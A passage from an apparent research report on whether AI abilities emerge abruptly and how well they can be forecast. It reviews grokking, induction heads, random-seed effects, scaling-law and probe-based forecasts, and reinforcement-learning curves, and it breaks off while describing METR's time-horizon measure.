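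The 2022 and 2023 papers are now mainly of historical interest. They study models that developers replaced long ago, and most of their evidence comes from one finished model at each size. Researchers have to follow a model during training to find out whether an ability itself appears abruptly.

### Delayed generalisation

The clearest case within a single training run is "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to solve new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned.

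In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

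The network had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. It converts each number into an angle, combines the two angles, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. For inputs *a* and *b*, it gives each candidate answer *c* a score made up of terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

A term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network used five values of *k*, called key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough in practice. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With *k* = 35, the same answer scores −0.99, so adding the two terms rules it out.

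Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they looked for them in earlier checkpoints. They calculated the network's loss after removing everything except those frequencies, which showed how well the rotation method worked by itself. They also calculated the loss after removing only those frequencies, which showed how well the network did without the method. Both measures changed gradually before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

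These measures divided training into three periods. The network first memorised the examples, then built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers. The loss came from weight decay, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks the network's weights. Accuracy jumped during this final period, when the general method was already in place. Testing only the network's answers would have shown almost no progress while it was building the method.

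This is good evidence that an abrupt score can hide gradual learning, but the researchers had to understand the finished network before they could measure its progress. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the measure that best tracked progress in modular addition differed from the one that worked for multiplication, a closely related task. For multiplication, the network's internal pattern looked disordered until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed it with mathematics suited to that operation. That analysis revealed a simple pattern and showed that the network uses a kind of logarithm to convert multiplication into addition.

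Grokking also depends on unusual training. The network trained on fewer than 4,000 sums, about 10,000 times each, and Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or a similar constraint. Developers of large language models use far more data and do not normally wait for a model to memorise all of it before it generalises.

### Induction heads

Induction heads form under conditions closer to ordinary language training. Transformers, the standard design for language models, contain attention heads, which control how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. An induction head is an attention head that helps the model continue a sequence it has already seen. When the first piece of a rare name such as "Baherwani" reappears in a text, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the piece that followed it.

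This usually takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head attaches to each token information about the one before it. The induction head uses it to find a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. This lets a model use new patterns in a prompt without changing its weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) tracked both the mechanism (induction heads) and the ability (in-context learning) during training. It measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, since a model that uses the text well should predict later tokens better. It identified induction heads by measuring how much attention each head gave to the expected earlier token in random sequences. Induction heads appeared and in-context learning improved during the same short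 period of training.

The same work tested whether the heads caused the improvement. An ordinary network with one layer cannot form an induction head, and it showed no abrupt change. When the researchers altered the network so that one layer was enough, the change appeared. In networks with two layers, the same alteration made the change happen earlier. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found the mechanism in a much larger model, Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. About 3% of those heads gave at least 30% of their attention weight to the expected token, and some gave up to 98%.

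The previous-token head forms before the ability appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, checked this in Pythia, a set of small language models with public checkpoints. After about 1 billion tokens of training, the score for previous-token heads was already roughly ten times its starting value, but the models could barely copy a repeated random sequence. By the next public checkpoint, at about 2 billion tokens, they gave the correct token in the repeated part roughly 16,000 times as much probability as they would have without the repetition. Howe found the same order in two generations of OLMo, another family of open models.

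Howe also trained 30 small networks that could learn to copy. The ability appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the previous-token head typically formed 975 steps earlier. In ten networks whose training data contained no repetition, neither the head nor the ability formed. But in an artificial language where knowing the previous token was useful for reasons other than copying, the head formed in all ten networks that could not learn to copy, so monitoring only this head would have produced ten false alarms.

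Howe's findings come from one author and very small networks, so they need replication. They show why an internal sign could give extra warning, but also why it isn't enough by itself. The false alarms happened because the head was necessary for the ability but not sufficient.

### Chance in training

Another possible cause of jumps is luck. Before training a network, a researcher chooses a random seed, a number that fixes the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Researchers usually train only one large model of each size, so they rarely learn whether another seed would have produced a different result. Howe's 30 networks differed only in their seeds, and all learned to copy, but at different times.

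In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each network size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, while the others mostly failed.

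As the networks grew, the share of successful seeds and the average score of the successful networks increased gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. Depending on the seed, scores could jump suddenly as network size increased or follow a nearly straight line.

To check whether strict scoring had created the two groups, the researchers switched to a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in each answer. The networks still fell into two groups. This goes against the strongest version of the 2023 argument, because each network either had the method or lacked it, however finely the researchers measured its errors. It also goes against the idea that an ability switches on at one fixed size.

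Networks still needed a minimum size to succeed. Successful networks first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied the number of layers, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied the number of heads. Most seeds began to succeed only at larger sizes, so a typical training run would have revealed the ability only in networks well above the minimum.

For a second task, counting, the researchers trained networks on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds for each network size. As they widened the networks, the average score first fell and then rose. The successful networks kept getting better, but the chance of success dropped at intermediate widths. Anyone extrapolating from the average could have concluded that larger networks were losing the ability.

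Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset an existing one, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

- With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%, because they did not give a valid multiple-choice answer.
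- With 10%, the copies split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing.
- With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around or above 25%.

A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached the 25% level with the 10% mixture. The smaller model's copies also fell into two groups by their loss on the MMLU questions, but their loss on the training data as a whole formed a single smooth group. A developer could not have told from the overall loss which copies had learned to answer.

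These copies had mostly learned the answer format, since 25% is no better than guessing. The result is therefore weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. It is more relevant to evaluations, because a model that has learned a subject well can still score zero if it doesn't produce valid answers.

The last task concerned grammar. Turning "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question requires moving the main verb's "does" to the front, not the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The training examples fitted either rule, so a network could learn the wrong rule and still get them all right. With three layers, 80 networks clustered around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules. With six layers, most reached 100%, but some scored 0% because the larger networks applied a rule more consistently, even when it was the wrong one.

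Chance affects lead time. Suppose that 10% of training runs at a small size produce some ability. A single run probably won't produce it, but ten runs have a 65% chance of producing it at least once, and 30 runs have a 96% chance. Repeating small runs could therefore reveal an ability before models are large enough to usually have it, but this would take a lot of computing time. Zhao and colleagues' addition networks each took up to six hours to train on one specialised chip, so training a tiny network of one size with 200 seeds could take 1,200 chip-hours.

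Testers can also make the opposite error, seeing a jump between two models when the probability of learning an ability has stayed the same. If a company trains one large model and it happens to lack an ability, the next model may have it even if the company has changed neither the size nor the data.

### Sparse attention patterns

Zhao and colleagues showed that success depends on chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what the successful models had learned. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The 154 checkpoints from each run also let them see when a model acquired an ability.

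They chose four simple tasks:

- copying the end of a repeated string
- repeating a word fragment that had appeared earlier
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two named people a sentence should end with

A model counted as having the ability if its most likely next token was correct at the end of training. In the string-copying task, some seeds never succeeded at the smaller sizes, but all ten succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The larger models also learned earlier on average. Models of the same size succeeded at widely different points in training, depending on the seed.

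In the runs the researchers examined closely, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose steeply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so strict scoring cannot explain the rise. But checkpoints later in training were 1,000 steps apart, so a gradual change over a few hundred steps would also look abrupt.

At the moment the model began to succeed, several attention heads became "sparse", meaning that they put most of their weight on the few tokens that mattered. Before then, a head might spread its weight almost evenly over the text.

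To test whether these patterns made the difference, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before the model succeeded and replaced its attention heads' patterns with those from the next checkpoint, without changing its weights. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. So the earlier model already had nearly everything else it needed, though its answers showed little sign of this. The method requires the later checkpoint, so it can explain a jump only after it has happened.

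They then built artificial tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, a network saw 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit depended on whether a particular set of three input bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and the network had to find that set among 560 possibilities. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the network found the right set for another output bit.

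The task became harder when each output depended on eight input bits, for which there are 12,870 possible sets. The network then made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps, without the long flat period, so the difficult part was finding those bits.

Longer inputs had a similar effect. In another task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, no unguided network made progress in 10,000 steps, whereas networks whose attention the researchers had guided began to improve after about 100 steps.

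These results suggest that a change in training method could make an ability appear earlier. Adding attention heads sped up learning on both artificial tasks. MLP-Mixer, a different design, learned the first task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the second. If a developer found a design that searched for such patterns more efficiently on real text, some abilities might appear in smaller models or earlier in training than previous runs had suggested.

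### What carries over to frontier models

The experiments establish that a model's loss curve can be smooth even when particular abilities change abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues point to the hypothesis that a model learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, so its average loss falls smoothly. The same averaging happens within a single task. When they tried several examples of the copying task, the same model learned them at different times. The score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions can therefore rise gradually even if the model learns to answer each question suddenly. Jumps between released models are a separate matter, which later evidence covers.

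It is much harder to say how often abrupt changes happen in frontier models. GPT-3 already had more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the 2026 experiments. Baherwani and colleagues describe their tasks as elementary and say they do not know whether the results hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Larger models learned the simple tasks earlier and more reliably, so a frontier model will almost certainly learn copying and list completion whatever its seed. Chance might still matter for abilities at the limit of what such a model can learn, but nobody has tested this by training a frontier model 200 times with different seeds.

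The tasks also differ from those that matter for deployment. Copying a string may depend on a few attention heads, whereas planning an experiment or breaking into a computer network requires many abilities. Progress on such a task could be gradual, because a model may get further each time one of its abilities improves, or abrupt if, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, a single weakness is holding back the other abilities. These experiments can't show which is more common.

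All of these networks learned only from examples, whereas frontier models also go through reinforcement learning. If a task has ten steps and the reward depends on getting all ten right, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time earns a reward about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80%, it earns a reward about 107 times in 1,000. Learning could speed up sharply once rewards become common, but developers can make the speedup more gradual by rewarding partial progress or starting with easier tasks. None of the experiments on grokking, induction heads or random seeds tested whether this speedup happens or whether these methods reduce it.

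Researchers may still have time to study an ability that appears suddenly during training. In the Pythia models, an ability could appear within 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, or about 0.7% of the run. In a 90-day training run, that would be about 15 hours. A developer that tested a checkpoint every week would probably see no sign of the ability in one test and find it fully formed in the next. If the ability appeared on day 60, the developer could study it during the remaining 30 days of training and any delay before release. If it appeared on day 89, or during a short final stage of reinforcement learning, the developer would have to do nearly all the study after training.

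## Tests of forecasting a model from smaller or unfinished training runs

An ability that appears late in a training run leaves little time for study unless the developer predicted it. Developers have good reason to forecast large runs, since a failed run is expensive. They usually train a series of small models and extrapolate the trend. This works well for predicting a model's loss, but less well for predicting its scores on particular tasks, which are a better measure of what the model can do.

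### Forecasting the loss

The developer trains several small models with the methods it plans to use for the large one, and measures the loss of each. It then fits a curve that relates loss to computation and reads off the value for the planned run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the curve as

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*.

*C* is the amount of computation and *L* is the loss. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict every next word of a text.

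The table shows an invented example with *a* = 0.5, *b* = −0.1 and *c* = 1.5, where *C* is a share of the planned run's computation.

| Share of the planned run's computation | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 3.491 (measured) |
| 1/100,000 | 3.081 (measured) |
| 1/10,000 | 2.756 (measured) |
| 1 | 2.00 (forecast) |

The two tenfold increases among the small models lowered the loss by 0.410 and 0.325. The second reduction is about 79% of the first. If that ratio holds, the next four tenfold increases should lower the loss by 0.26, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13, which gives the forecast of 2.00. But small measurement errors grow in this calculation. If the developer had measured the third model's loss as 2.766 instead of 2.756, the forecast would have been 2.08, a change about eight times as large as the measurement error.

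Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss from smaller models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its computation, without using any partial results from the run itself. The forecast closely matched GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI published this only once the model was finished and withheld the model's size and training computation, so outsiders could neither use the forecast in advance nor repeat it.

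A later test in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that such forecasts need care. They fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, then tested the curves' predictions on models with 268 million. These were about eight times the size of the largest models used for fitting, but needed roughly 60 times as much computation because bigger models also train on more data.

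The result depended mainly on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly each batch of examples changes the weights. When the researchers tried only four combinations at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 combinations the curve was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Trying many combinations is practical at small sizes, since a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one chip.

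Larger models were easier to tune. The share of randomly chosen settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning could therefore create a false jump in performance. If it holds back the small models more than the large one, the large one will beat the trend they set.

Distant forecasts remained unreliable even with careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues compared several curves, each based on a different sample of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because they implied different values for the irreducible loss. OpenAI's successful forecast across a factor of 10,000 shows that a long forecast can work, but it is only one published success, by a company with far more resources than most researchers have.

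### From loss to a task score

To forecast a task score, the developer needs another curve, which converts loss into the score. One common choice is

score = *p* + *q* × e^(*r* × loss),

where the developer fits *p*, *q* and *r* separately for each task.

OpenAI used a more direct method to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It related the average logarithm of the pass rate to computation, using small models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

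GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task, Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when the actual outcome might suggest otherwise. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor result, but GPT-4 did well.

Converting loss to a score is the least reliable step in the forecast, for several reasons. For example, if every small model performs no better than chance, their scores contain no trend to extend.

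*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies another problem, which arises in multiple-choice tests because a model's choice depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.05, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 0.30, three times as much, but gives the wrong one 0.35, so it answers incorrectly.

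The mix of training data also affects test scores. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same design and data sources, but mixed the sources in different proportions. With equal computation, the two series got different scores on a test of common sense and a test of reasoning. Publicly available models with the same loss also got different scores. Loss gives every token equal weight, although some tokens are much more informative about a particular skill. When Ge and colleagues weighted the tokens by how well they predicted each skill, the mean squared error of their forecasts fell to around 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly three percentage points.

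### How often scores follow a simple curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) measured how common these problems are. It examined 46 tasks on which another group had tested models of many sizes, to see whether scores followed a simple curve as loss fell. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other tasks, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, rose abruptly, varied too much from model to model, or showed no trend.

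Some trends also depended on choices that seem minor, such as which text researchers used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different data, researchers measure their loss on a shared text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training data when they measured loss on one shared text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on program code.

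Ten of the tasks also appeared in a separate project that had trained its own models. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one project but followed a clean curve in the other. The projects differed in model design, question wording and the number of answer options.

These results are strong evidence against assuming that an untested ability will follow a smooth curve. They are weaker evidence about how wrong a forecast would be, because the 39% counts tasks that fit a simple curve, and a noisy trend can still support a rough prediction. A trend may also not show up because the models are too similar. On a reading test called BoolQ, scores showed no trend in one project, whose models covered only a narrow range of loss, but showed a clearer trend across the other project's wider range. Lourie and colleagues also note that their data came from only two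 projects and that better methods may overcome some of the problems.

### Forecasts that use more than the loss

Patel and colleagues forecast from their measures of how closely a model follows an expert's solution, rather than from the loss. They record statistics such as whether each of the expert's tokens is among the model's top five predictions. They combine these in 80 ways and pick the one that best predicts later checkpoints from earlier ones.

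They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at the end of the full run, which was about 18 times as long (1.4 million steps). The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation.

The average combines results that varied widely between tests. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, the new method's forecast was off by 0.3 points and the forecast based on loss by 9.4. On an easy science test, the new method was off by 4.9 points and the loss-based forecast by only 0.1. All ten tests were fairly simple. For harder tests, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, Patel and colleagues extrapolated their own measures across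 a roughly fourfold increase in computation but did not forecast the final accuracy. They also tested only one model family and included no tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps.

Forecasts can also use models that others have already built. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results on six tests for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pre-training computation, they estimated a score that 98% of models should not exceed after all further training. With 10^24 arithmetic operations of pre-training, for example, that score is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

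They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next period, which was usually three months long. On four of the six tests, the share of new models at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. More new models than intended exceeded it on hard mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions. Training methods had improved, so developers could get better performance from the same amount of computation.

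This is reassuring about broad knowledge and reasoning tests over a few months, but the two points measure only how many models crossed the boundary, and a model that crosses it can still be far above it. A constant boundary that ignored computation had an average error of 3.6 points over the six tests, only moderately worse than the 2.2 points for the best curve. Zhang and colleagues also checked only amounts of computation that appeared in both periods, so they tested whether a boundary lasts but not whether it can predict a much larger model's performance.

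### Abilities that small models do not have

All these methods need some measurable progress to extrapolate from. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a way to forecast an ability when every available model still scores no better than chance. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished or partly trained model further on examples of one task.

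A fine-tuned model begins to improve at a task at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. In other words, fine-tuning reveals the ability in weaker models. The more examples the researchers used, the weaker the models in which it appeared. They described each set of results with

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

*L* is the model's pre-training loss, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, *B* is the score from guessing, and *A* is how quickly the score rises as the loss falls below *E*. If *E* is 2.0, a model with a loss of 2.3 scores *B*, and its score rises only when its loss falls below 2.0. Snell and colleagues measured how *E* changed with the number of fine-tuning examples *D*, and fitted the formula *E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *c*. They then extended this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast *E* for models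 that had not been fine-tuned.

They tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The four tests covered academic subjects, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. The forecasts of *E* were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) on all four. In the best cases, the method worked with models trained with a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared.

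An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a lot of computation. On the invented curve above, lowering the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about six times as much computation. The test was also retrospective, since larger open models already had these abilities. To forecast a dangerous ability this way, a developer would have to collect examples of the dangerous work, often several hundred or more, and train models to do it. That may be justified under strict security, but few outsiders could check the result.

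Developers can also use a model's internal activity to predict its test results during training. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained a probe, a small separate network that estimates the chance of a correct answer from this activity as the model processes a question. The model does not have to write an answer, so a set of tests on an OLMo-3-7B checkpoint took about 3 minutes instead of 47. For a version that writes long chains of reasoning, the probe was about 232 times as fast as ordinary testing.

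A probe trained on the checkpoint at 200,000 steps still worked on the last one, at around 1.4 million steps. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the probe gave the first a higher estimate about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the probe needs the later checkpoint's internal activity, so it can't forecast how a checkpoint will perform before that checkpoint exists. It is mainly useful for testing often with little compute, which helps when the danger is that an ability appears between two scheduled tests.

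The probe can also misjudge the size of a change. When Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, the checkpoint's real score fell from 50% to 29%, while the probe's estimate fell only from 52% to 46%. And a probe is trained on questions that an earlier checkpoint sometimes answered correctly, so it can't be trained for a task at which no checkpoint has ever succeeded.

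### A blind forecast of one ability

Howe has made the most precise forecasts of when an abrupt ability will appear. He forecast when small networks would learn to copy a repeated sequence, which they do suddenly after a previous-token head has formed. From his first networks, he derived the rule that the ability should appear between 825 and 1,125 training steps after the score for previous-token heads reaches 0.10.

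Howe then stopped adjusting the rule and applied it to ten new networks, which had different random seeds, were wider than the originals and saw less repetition in training. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten. He also trained three networks on data without repetition, so that they could not learn to copy, and the rule did not predict the ability for any of them. In a second blind test, with a new artificial language, nine out of ten forecasts were right, which is consistent with intervals designed to be right 90% of the time.

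Loss would have been far less useful. It predicted the order in which the original 30 networks would learn to copy as accurately as the internal sign did, but typically only 50 steps ahead, compared with the sign's 975.

The rule failed when Howe changed other settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, made the gap between the sign and the ability 2.27 times as long. He found a more stable pattern across 80 runs, in which the sign appeared about 84% of the way from the start of training to the arrival of the ability. His new rule was that the ability should arrive between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the sign appeared. This held for all five networks in a third blind test, at a learning rate he had not used before.

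Howe also found that he could avoid the false alarms in the language where previous-token heads are useful for other reasons by requiring both a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying before raising an alarm. The combined rule raised no alarm in the ten networks that could not learn to copy, and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the ten that could.

Howe recorded his predictions in his own public repository, not with a third party, and the results still need independent replication. Replication should be cheap, because he used a single consumer graphics card. Finding a sign that predicts other abilities is harder, because researchers had already worked out how induction heads form, but Howe writes that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A large developer also usually has only one run of each kind, and no runs in which the ability cannot form, so it could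 not measure the rate of false alarms as he did.

### Reinforcement learning

The GPT-4 forecasts covered only pre-training, which at that time accounted for most of a model's ability. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Newer models depend much more on later training. Zhang and colleagues found that pre-trained models were already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. A forecast of pre-training alone would therefore miss much of a newer model's final ability.

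In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues looked for a similar law for reinforcement learning. They describe the average reward, such as the share of problems a model solves, with an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the reward at the start and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* controls how steeply it improves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers this work, reports that the experiments took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. It also reports that a larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters after the larger model had used a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation, so a curve fitted to a small model cannot be applied unchanged to a larger one.

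For roughly the first 1,000 steps, reward rose quickly and almost in a straight line. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve only to later steps, so it does not help predict this early phase. Many of the training methods they compared stopped improving early or became unstable and got worse with more computation. Predictability therefore also depends on choosing a stable method.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule, in which each doubling of computation adds the same amount to the reward. Both fitted the existing data very well. Forecasts made by extending the curves to twice the computation were highly reliable for mathematics and the average score, but varied more for programming and planning.

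An invented example with *R*₀ = 20%, *A* = 80%, *B* = 1 and *C*_mid = 8 shows why two curves can fit equally well and then diverge.

| Computation | S-shaped curve | Same gain from each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 60% | 60% |
| 32 | 68% | 70% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 128 | 76% | 90% |

A developer whose data stop at 16 cannot tell the curves apart. At twice that amount the curves differ by two percentage points, which hardly matters, but at eight times they differ by about 14 points, enough to change a decision. The S-shaped curve levels off only late in training, and most researchers cannot afford to train that long, so they have little data on where the ceiling is.

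### An average score and one dangerous ability

An average is easier to forecast than any of its parts because errors partly cancel. Suppose a developer forecasts 100 task scores, each typically wrong by 10 percentage points, and the errors are independent. The forecast of the average will typically be wrong by only one point, but the forecast for the task that matters could still be wrong by 10 points or more. In Patel and colleagues' ten forecasts, the average error was 2.4 points, but individual errors ranged from 0.1 to 6.9. If a company would restrict a model that scored 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge, a forecast of 45% that could be wrong by 6.9 points would not settle whether the company needs to prepare.

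Abilities that small models rarely show are even harder to forecast. OpenAI left out the hardest HumanEval problems because the small models solved them too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate. These rare abilities are also the most likely to surprise people. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That is practical for programs, since a computer can check 3,000 of them in an afternoon, but not for laboratory procedures that a person has to supervise.

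Patel and colleagues' method looks promising here because the model doesn't need to succeed at the task. Experts could write out a dangerous procedure, keep it secure, and measure how well successive checkpoints predict each step. This would show whether a model is acquiring the knowledge, but not what a novice could do with the model's help.

The forecasts in these studies concern exam questions, programming exercises, reasoning problems and copying, so they are indirect evidence about whether a model's ability to help with weapons or attacks on computer networks can be forecast. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped that others would do the same. A company would learn much more from a registered forecast of one dangerous ability, later checked against the finished model, than from another accurate forecast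 of average performance.

### Warning in calendar time

Researchers usually report how far ahead they can forecast in computation or training steps. To convert these into calendar time, we can assume, for illustration only, that pre-training takes 90 days, that reinforcement learning takes another 20, and that both proceed at a constant speed. We can also assume that the largest training runs each year use four times as much computation as the year before.

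| Method | How far ahead it has worked | Warning in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law from small models (OpenAI) | From 1/10,000 of the computation for loss, and 1/1,000 for programming | Up to the whole run, 90 days |
| Boundary from earlier models (Zhang and colleagues) | The next period, usually three months | About 3 months |
| Tracking an expert's solution (Patel and colleagues) | 18 times the training steps | About 85 days, from day 5 to day 90 |
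| Fine-tuning small models (Snell and colleagues) | Up to 4 times the computation | Up to a year |
| Internal precursor (Howe) | About 16% of the time until the ability appears | About 9 days, if it appears on day 60 |
| Reinforcement-learning curve | Twice the computation | 10 days, from day 10 to day 20 |

Probing is not in the table because it gives no advance warning of its own. If slow tests limit a company to one checkpoint a week, a probe might let it test one every day and so find a new ability up to six days sooner.

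A developer can gain more time by training its small models months before the large run, but only if it has already settled on its methods and data, which is often unrealistic. If the developer changes the data mixture shortly before the run, Ge and colleagues' results suggest that the old conversion from loss to task scores may no longer hold.

Forecasts based on computation also tend to give dates that are too late. If computation grows fourfold a year and better methods double what developers get from each unit of it, effective computation grows eightfold a year. An ability that needs four times today's computation would then arrive in eight months instead of twelve. Zhang and colleagues saw such a shift in mathematics, where new models kept exceeding the best results that older models had reached with the same computation.

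Any delay before external release adds to these warning times. Nine or ten days is enough to rerun automated tests, tighten security or pause the run. Three months may be enough for outside experts to test safeguards. Only the longest warning in the table would leave time for a year-long trial with volunteers, and Snell and colleagues' method gives that much warning only in its best cases.

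## Trends across released models and the record of forecasters

A developer that forecasts its own next model relies on inside knowledge of its data and methods. Outsiders can use a simpler method: plot the scores of released models against their release dates and extend the line. Most use one of two series. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. METR publishes the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Both series rose quickly and without large breaks through 2025 and 2026, while scores on some narrower tests jumped.

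### How the two series work

A single benchmark soon stops being informative. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, on which scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small may be noise.

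Epoch AI avoids this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty, 37 of them according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The method resembles the one that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ. Each test has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score is

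1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units better scores 88%. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The oldest and newest models can be compared even if they took none of the same tests, as long as the models between them took overlapping sets of tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

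METR starts from people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time people needed. The curve has the form

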